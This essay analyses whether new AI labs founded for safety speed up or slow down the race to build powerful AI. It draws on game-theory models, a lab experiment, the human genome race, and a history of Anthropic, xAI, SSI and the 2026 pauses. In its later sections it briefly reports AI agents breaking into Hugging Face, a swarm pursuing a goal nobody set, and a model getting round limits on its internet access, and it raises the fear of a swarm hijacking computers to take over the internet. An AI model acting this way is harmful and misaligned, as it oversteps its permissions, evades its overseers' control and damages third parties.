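*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI's launch, models a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

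A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team would do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

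s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e·n),

or full safety if the result is above 1. An extra team lowers s because each team is then less likely to be the winner, the only one whose carelessness does any harm.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Take μ = 2, so that a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by moving halfway up the range of capability. If three teams with e = 1 know only their own capability, the probability of disaster is

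1 − nμ ÷ [(n + 1)(ne − e + 1)] = 1 − 6 ÷ 12 = 50%.

The other cases come out as follows.

| Teams | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

In this model, adding a third team makes a disaster more likely whatever the teams know, but halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk by more than the third team raises it. If each team knows its own capability, the risk stays the same when a third team joins and enmity falls from 1 to about 0.63. A counterweight lab could therefore reduce the risk if its arrival made the teams much less hostile, but that is hard to expect of a lab founded out of fear that a rival would win. Musk's 2016 emails about DeepMind suggest an enmity close to 1, though researchers at the two labs worked together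 to develop RLHF.

More teams can also lower the risk. When μ = 4, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team cuts the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The result depends on skill mattering much more than risk-taking.

The model leaves out two things that matter for OpenAI. It has no timeline, so it can't show whether an extra team brings AI sooner. All the teams also have the same attitude to disaster, so none can care more about safety than the others.

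### Does the newcomer add resources or divide them?

Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk a bomb that would set the atmosphere alight. He later decided to go ahead if the chance of that was no more than about three in a million. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, starts from this episode and models players who decide how tightly to restrict a technology that might destroy them all. Looser restrictions strengthen a player's technology and improve the player's chance of winning a prize, but also make the technology more likely to pass an unknown threshold beyond which everyone loses.

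In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A more careful player reduces its own chance of winning without reducing the risk, so it does better to loosen its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the number of players and the preferences of the one who most wants to win.

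If this is right, founding a careful lab is close to pointless, because its caution either disappears or achieves nothing. But this conclusion assumes that a second careless lab adds no danger beyond that of the first. If each lab's systems add their own risk, a careful lab that takes the place of a careless one lowers the total risk.

Polborn's abstract says that players beyond the second reduce recklessness. His condition for an equilibrium can be rearranged to show how strong the pressure to loosen restrictions is with N players:

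pressure = α × (N − 1)π ÷ [N(N + π)]

α measures the extent to which stronger technology decides who wins, and π is the value of winning to the player who wants it most, on a scale where the loss from a catastrophe is 1. A lone player feels no pressure. If π = 0.5, the pressure is 0.100α with two players, 0.095α with three and 0.083α with four. If π = 3, it is 0.300α with two, 0.333α with three and 0.321α with four. A third player therefore reduces the pressure only if the player who most wants to win values winning less than avoiding a catastrophe (π < 1).

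The big change comes when a lone developer gets its first rival. Google and Facebook both had well-funded AI labs before 2015, so the field had already passed that point. By Polborn's reasoning, OpenAI's arrival would have changed little unless OpenAI was more eager to win than the existing labs were.

A year later Polborn and two co-authors at the University of Chicago reached nearly the opposite conclusion about additional firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and doom is more likely.

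The two models differ in what a firm gives up by being cautious. In the 2025 model, it gives up only a chance of winning. In the 2026 model, it uses researchers and computers for safety that it could have used to go faster, and a firm with a smaller share of the total has less to spare.

The Chicago model also has a critical number of firms. With fewer firms, they expect to gain from achieving AGI, but with more, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, quoted by her employer, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. Altman reasoned similarly when he first proposed OpenAI to Musk.

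In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the probability of doom depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

One of the main points in dispute is therefore whether OpenAI divided the field's resources or added to them. It did some of each. It took scarce researchers from Google and Facebook, which roughly fits the Chicago assumption that total resources are fixed. Its donors' money was mostly new to AI research. Microsoft's billions are harder to classify, because Microsoft would probably have spent much of that money on its own programme.

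In the Chicago model, a newcomer can still be useful. A government-funded project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful. A private firm can have the same effect if it convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors then have less reason to rush. OpenAI's founders promised to put safety first, but nothing forced them to keep the promise. A lab that needs investors and customers also stands to lose much more by going slowly than a government-funded project does.

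### One careful lab among racing ones

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that each new lab brings its own computers. The model covers a "takeoff", the time between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but delays the lab's profits and lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain.

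A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·w.

N is the number of labs, r is a monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and w is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. The formula multiplies r by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The rest of the formula reflects the contest, in which each month a lab saves takes some of the prize away from its rivals. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and w = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, the threshold would be 0.25%.

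| Labs | Threshold for a month's delay | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The levels in this table depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three racing labs would spend 50% of their computing on capability. When he tried a probability of 25% at full speed, the common rule lowered the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12%, no value of κ makes three labs race at the assumed speed, so the model can't be fitted. Many researchers in Grace's surveys put the danger from AI below that,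 though she did not ask about a takeoff at full speed.

The results for a single lab that slows down are more useful here. If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. Gan finds that one lab's modest restraint can even lead its rivals to speed up, if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab gains.

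Combining two of Gan's results gives a rough estimate of how a lab founded for safety affects risk. Two racing labs give a 53% risk. Adding a third raises it to 75% if the newcomer races like the others, and to 57% if it does hardly any capability research. Part of the 4-point increase from 53% to 57% comes from Gan's way of dividing the hazard, in which each lab counts half of the danger from its own research when there are two labs but only a third when there are three. Without that effect, the restrained lab might make no difference. Such a lab could still help by doing safety research that the others use, but in Gan's model the labs respond by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls to 66%, whereas it would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old pace.

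In these models, labs never learn that a rival is better or worse than they feared, and they never come to trust one another. A lab founded for safety might change the field most by affecting whom the others trust, but the only term in the equations above that represents this is Armstrong's enmity, and it does so very crudely.

### What rivals know about one another

In the Armstrong model, the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team takes big risks when it knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind. If real labs behaved this way, the public scoreboards on which they compare their models would be a hazard.

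Later models give different results. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu finds that a race is usually less risky when everyone's capability is public than when each competitor knows only its own. Competitors compete less when they learn they are far apart, and this usually outweighs the danger when they learn they are close. The exception is when a small lead almost decides the race. He also drops the assumption that only the winner's caution matters, and finds that the race is more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness counts.

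Knowledge may also matter in a different way when labs can respond to each other over time, because a lab can hardly agree to slow down if it can't tell whether its rival has done so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a pause to the maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability outruns safety. Under certain conditions, including one on how much the firms discount the future, the only equilibrium for two firms that start level with safety is to race at full speed for ever. Such a race can happen even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Gan, summarising this work, adds that a high enough risk does rule out permanent racing and that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

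The most surprising result in Gan's model is that if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, the labs would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each lab would also have reason to weigh the danger its research creates for everyone, because advancing the shared frontier would put its own survival at risk too. This argument for publishing is quite different from the ones people made when OpenAI was founded.

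OpenAI's early policy did not test this result, which holds only if every lab publishes everything immediately. A lab that publishes while its competitors keep their work private gives them its findings and gets little back, as Karpathy complained in 2018. Gan notes that even a delay in publishing brings back some of the race, and that the model leaves out foreign labs that would read the papers without contributing.

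Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI products whose safety is uncertain. If being first brings a large advantage, firms release too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from what goes wrong with a competitor's product. If every firm waits, too few enter, and products come out too late or not at all. Nothing in the record suggests that Google delayed its chatbot to learn from a competitor's mistakes, though its long hesitation might have looked like this kind of waiting, with OpenAI testing the product for everyone else.

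### Volunteers in a simulated race

Formal models assume that labs calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play such a game for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and earned them more immediately. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

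Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that a winner would lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People took chances even in the 90% group, where playing Unsafe could raise their expected winnings. In a nine-round game, someone in that group who plays Unsafe once against an opponent who never does wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected 90 points instead of the 50 from a tie. If both play Unsafe once, they tie again, but each has a 10% risk of losing everything and can expect only 45 points.

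The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those with 60% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and a separate test of each person's taste for risk did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

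The researchers devised the analyses behind the title's finding after seeing these results. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect was much smaller, and no longer clearly different from zero, in the type of regression they had planned beforehand, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. Part of the pattern may reflect pairs that were reckless from the start, not recklessness spreading from one competitor to the other.

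The effect of falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against an opponent who chose Safe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

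The larger problem with applying the experiment to OpenAI is that every player had exactly one opponent, so the results can't show what happens when a competitor enters. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the fear about AI is that one lab's recklessness would hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limitations. A better experiment would vary the number of players and pay some of them for safety instead of speed.

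### Celera and the Human Genome Project

The race to sequence the human genome began when a new company challenged a public project. American government agencies and Britain's Wellcome Trust largely funded the Human Genome Project, which started in 1990 and aimed to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for $200 million to $300 million, about a tenth of the public budget.

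The public project reacted quickly. Within days the Wellcome Trust greatly increased its funding for the British part of the work. That autumn the American leaders moved the finishing date up to 2003 and added an earlier goal, a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project declared the sequence finished in April 2003.

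If the public genome project would otherwise have finished in 2005 as planned, Celera's arrival sped it up by about two years. The effect may have been smaller, because the public laboratories could also buy the new Perkin-Elmer sequencing machines that Celera relied on, which would have sped them up anyway. Two of the project's leading scientists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had already proposed a faster, rougher sequence in the mid-1990s but had not won enough support. Celera probably created the urgency that got their idea adopted, much as GPT-3 helped along work that DeepMind had already begun.

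The race also led the public project to deliver a draft first, in 2000. The draft had many gaps, and the laboratories needed almost three more years to fill most of them. Most users still benefited from having it early, and its mistakes did nobody serious harm because later work could correct them. This makes the case a poor guide to a race in which some mistakes might be irreversible.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied the genes that Celera sequenced first. The company sold access to its data and restricted its use until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which took two years at most. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start, and followed individual genes as they became freely available. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of products such as diagnostic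 tests by about 20% to 30%. A later study by Williams and Bhaven Sampat found no such effect from gene patents, so the harm seems to have come from Celera's particular terms and not from ownership in general.

Williams's result bears on how a newcomer treats its discoveries. She did not set out to judge whether Celera's entry was good on balance, and without Celera, scientists might have had to wait longer for some of the genes in her study. The parallel at OpenAI is its move from publishing its methods to withholding them with GPT-4. The comparison is loose, because the genes became free within two years and the details of GPT-4 did not.

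Celera's founders wanted to make money and to work faster than the public genome project, whereas in AI the newcomer was the non-profit. The two cases are still comparable in how a rich, established organisation reacts to a credible challenge. Celera announced a date, a method and a budget, and the genome project changed its plans within months. Of these, OpenAI announced only a budget in 2015, and DeepMind carried on much as before. Google reacted as the genome project had only after ChatGPT threatened a specific part of its business.

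### Speed and quality in structural biology

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used structural biology to measure how much quality scientists give up when they hurry. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of how well each shape fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein had looked before anyone worked out its shape. Proteins that had looked more important attracted more competing teams, and those teams finished faster and produced worse structures.

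Promising proteins might be harder to solve, which would also explain their poorer structures. To check, Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose careers depended less on publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker. The proteins were no easier for the consortia, so this is good evidence that the race caused most of the loss in quality.

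*Scooped!*, a companion study, measured what teams lost by coming second. A beaten team's paper received about 20% fewer citations and was 18% less likely to appear in a leading journal. Structural biologists surveyed for the study expected a larger penalty, so scientists may cut corners to avoid a defeat that would hurt them less than they think. Musk's advice to overestimate competitors would have the same effect on a lab.

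Structural biology differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison. Structural biologists can redo a poor structure, and the team that comes second still earns nearly half of the credit. Leading AI labs may believe that the first to build AGI will win nearly everything. If so, Hill and Stein's results would understate the pressure these labs feel. Hill and Stein also compare crowded problems with less crowded ones, so their study doesn't show how one additional team affects the teams already there.

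Of the groups in this evidence, the consortia are the most like a lab founded to be careful. They did better work on the most contested proteins because their funding and careers did not depend on being first. OpenAI had a similar arrangement while donors funded it, but gave most of it up when it took on investors in 2019.

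## Have later labs founded on safety sped the race up or slowed it down?

Several of OpenAI's competitors were founded on the same argument as OpenAI itself. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with six former colleagues. They wanted, in effect, an alternative to OpenAI under Altman. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach summarizes their thesis as the view that powerful AI is coming whether or not labs that care about safety are at the front of the field, so it is better to have them there. Altman had made much the same argument to Musk in 2015, when he wanted an alternative to Google.

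Musk returned to the idea of a counterweight in 2023 with xAI, which he described as a competitor to OpenAI. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, report that he wanted to build a good AGI whose purpose would be to understand the universe. Kyle Kosic, who had come from OpenAI, gave a reason closer to the one behind OpenAI's founding in 2015, saying that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities". Musk launched xAI less than six months after signing the letter that asked labs to pause.

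Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, resigned the following May. In June 2024 he founded the next of these labs, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that it would build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and would be protected from short-term commercial pressure. Of the three labs, it was the most intent on avoiding a race over products, but it still planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stayed ahead.

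### Where the people and the money came from

| Lab | Where its first people had worked | Stated reason | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | Show that a leading company can build AI carefully, and lead others to do the same | $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022, $81 billion from its stock market debut in 2026 |
| xAI (2023) | Mostly Google and DeepMind | Build an AGI that tries to understand the universe; keep AI out of the hands of a few companies | $20 billion in one round in 2026, after several earlier ones |
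| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Mainly OpenAI | Build safe superintelligence without other products to distract from it | $1 billion in 2024, $2 billion in 2025 |

Of 22 people at these labs (seven Anthropic founders, twelve early xAI staff and three Safe Superintelligence founders), most had already worked at OpenAI, Google or DeepMind. Researchers have also kept moving between labs. For example, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic in 2024 and then to Thinking Machines.

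Much of Anthropic's funding was new to the contest over the largest models. Its first round came from investors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had paid for AI safety research for years. Most of the second came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also said he worried about AI risk. Neither would have been likely to fund bigger models at Google. Amazon then invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, much as Microsoft had backed OpenAI, because it lacked a leading model of its own. Google, which OpenAI's founders had set out to offset, also invested more than $2 billion in Anthropic, a rival to OpenAI.

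So these labs brought in new money and split the field's researchers among more companies. Under the University of Chicago model, splitting researchers makes a race faster and more dangerous, while new money can make it safer only if there are few labs. A field that gains labs faster than researchers also pays more for each researcher. Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion, or roughly $100 million per employee.

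Money and famous founders did not guarantee xAI influence. A commenter in the online discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* points out that xAI has lost many of its founders, particularly those who worked on pretraining. Another thinks xAI would not have sold Anthropic a large part of its computing power if it had been close to the lead. If that is right, the lab Musk founded as a counterweight now supplies one of the companies it was meant to compete with.

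### Why Anthropic wanted to be at the frontier

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest defence of a safety lab that competes at the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, claims that by building carefully, Anthropic could reduce the total risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". OpenAI's founders never made such a counterfactual claim so plainly.

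The mechanism is a race to the top, which Anthropic also hoped its safety policy would start. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its good practices if they want the same recruits. Amodei says he asks people who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

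The race to the top works better for the leading company, but Amodei also concedes the main objection to his position, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that a company in second place can still set an example. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the improvement in practice makes up for the faster race.

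### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

The strongest evidence of restraint by Anthropic comes from its first two years. It finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Claude came out on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

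If Anthropic had launched Claude between June and August 2022, it would have come out three to five months before ChatGPT. Assuming the public would have taken to Claude as it did to ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint delayed the rush among the large companies by about that long. That is a real effect for a company with few staff, and by waiting Anthropic probably missed out on the position in the consumer market that OpenAI still holds.

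But rumours that Anthropic was about to launch this chatbot had hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT, even though Anthropic had held its product back. The episode suggests that one lab's restraint lasts only until another lab is ready. It also shows that a lab can intensify the race without releasing anything, if rivals know it is capable.

### The dispute over Claude 3

By 2024 Anthropic was no longer holding back. On 4 March it announced Claude 3 and reported that the largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra on most standard tests. This angered some people in AI safety, who had understood that Anthropic would stay close behind the leaders without advancing the frontier, although its public statements had been vaguer.

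Critics said the release was "bad for race dynamics". In an online discussion that month, one writer suggested that critics could have two fears in mind, that rivals might test their next models less before release or that they might move researchers and computers from safety to capabilities.

The writer imagined OpenAI releasing its next model three months early to answer Claude 3. OpenAI could not save much time on pretraining or RLHF, because the new model had to be better than Claude 3, but it could shorten user testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The writer did not expect that one hurried model to be catastrophic. The danger was that OpenAI would get used to short tests and still rely on them when a model was dangerous. A badly tested model might instead lead to longer tests the next time if it embarrassed its maker, as Bing's chatbot had embarrassed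 Microsoft.

The writer doubted that OpenAI would move its safety staff to capabilities work, because the two groups had different skills and motives, and outsiders would have heard about it. The writer found it more plausible that future computers and new recruits would go to capabilities instead of safety. Claude 3 was also only slightly ahead of its competitors, and Google had already published Gemini Ultra's results. A model a year ahead of everything else would have been a much greater shock. The writer concluded that the release probably did little harm, and that Anthropic's place among the leading labs had led OpenAI to do more on safety. The writer also raised an obvious objection. If the safety work Anthropic made fashionable is inadequate, its example gives every lab false confidence.

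On 13 May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and *The Washington Post* later reported that the company had squeezed its safety testing into one week. That month OpenAI also broke up its superalignment team, which it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products.

That looks like what the critics predicted, but it is hard to attribute it to Claude 3. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it was competing with Google. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, so the dispute began before Claude 3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3, so there is no sign that it rushed out a successor. Anthropic's continued presence as a third strong competitor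 probably mattered more than any one launch, but nobody has found a way to measure that effect.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for help in slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures, says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow everyone down together. It asks the American government to support international work on technical and political means of controlling how fast companies automate AI research. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown.

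The signatories include Schulman, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws.

In June, Anthropic had become the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, which makes the letter weaker evidence of a staff revolt than it first appears, and better evidence that the companies wanted someone to limit the race.

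Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons to slow improvements in capability. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal that nobody had set. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps.

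1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

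Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would do it too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

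The agreement was more limited than this suggests. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one. Amodei was most worried about this situation because it would hide the acceleration without reducing it.

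Governments were less willing. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States could not pause because China would not.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It brought in xAI, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, but its promises don't address how fast the companies work.

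### The pauses, and what rivals did meanwhile

The labs also stopped some of their own work during 2026.

| When | What the lab stopped | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | Anthropic paused some training too, then released an updated Fable model on 1 September |
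| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, some higher-risk reinforcement learning | OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Late September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after one of them got round limits on its internet access | Anthropic kept developing at about twice its speed of a year earlier, by METR's estimate, and Google released Gemini Neon by late November |
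| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic continued to update its models, and OpenAI itself had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by 26 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models | OpenAI and Google had both released new models in the preceding weeks; OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence the same day but announced no delay |

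The August dates come from the two companies' own posts. The companies and the press gave slightly different accounts of what prompted OpenAI to stop in late September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents of these months, and Mowshowitz mentions the November releases in *AI #196*.

No row shows a lab stopping work because a rival had stopped. Both labs paused at about the same time in August, but each was dealing with incidents in its own tests. Within hours, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but no lab matched Anthropic's delay in November.

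The table is poor evidence of cause, though. A model released during a rival's pause was in training months before, so its release doesn't show that its maker took advantage of the pause. Companies rarely announce when a training run starts. Releases had been just as frequent before anyone paused. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, counted new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI within a single month in June and July. To see whether rivals responded, an outsider would need to know how much computing power they gave to capabilities work before and after the pause. Gan's model predicts that rivals would slow a little if one of three labs nearly stopped, but none of these pauses came close to that.

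### How much did Anthropic's delay slow it down?

Amodei called the November delay substantial because, he said, American labs are usually within a few months of one another and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would erase about half its lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him calling the hold-ups "costly delays".

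Another comparison makes the delay look small. Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping. At that speed, 12 months bring as much progress as 24 months did at the old pace. If six weeks of it disappear entirely, the year still brings

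(12 − 1.5) × 2 = 21 months

of progress at the old pace. So the delay takes back three of the 12 extra months. The true figure is lower, because Anthropic did not stop smaller research projects, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes. It could be higher if Anthropic extends the delay, which Amodei says he will do if he is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic used the time to move people from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved and that more than 100 other employees were following them. In 2024 the writer on Claude 3 had thought the two groups' skills were too different for labs to move people easily from safety to capabilities. Moving people the other way was evidently practical, at least into security and monitoring.

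Amodei also announced a rule aimed at the source of the speed-up. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety work can continue. He proposed that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is a small fraction of the time between models, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the 14-day rule a small first step.

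The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after it joined the stock market. This doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares may have risen for other reasons. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the UA.News article, reports that a broker recommended the shares that day and that a widely followed index added them.

### Trust, or enforcement?

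Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer slowing down together but each does better by racing. Which remedy would work depends on whether that is accurate. Suppose, using invented values, that for each lab slowing together is worth 3, racing together is worth 1, and slowing alone is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 4, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by racing whatever its rival does, and only enforcement will stop them.

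A lab that truly fears a catastrophe might value racing alone at only 2. It would then prefer to slow down if its rival did. If q is the probability that the rival will slow down, slowing is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so the lab slows when

3q > 1 + q, or q > ½.

In this second case, the labs need assurance about one another more than they need punishment. Embedded evaluators could provide that assurance by confirming that a rival had stopped.

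OpenAI's public statements fit the second case. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wrote in its 30 November essay that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It also said its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

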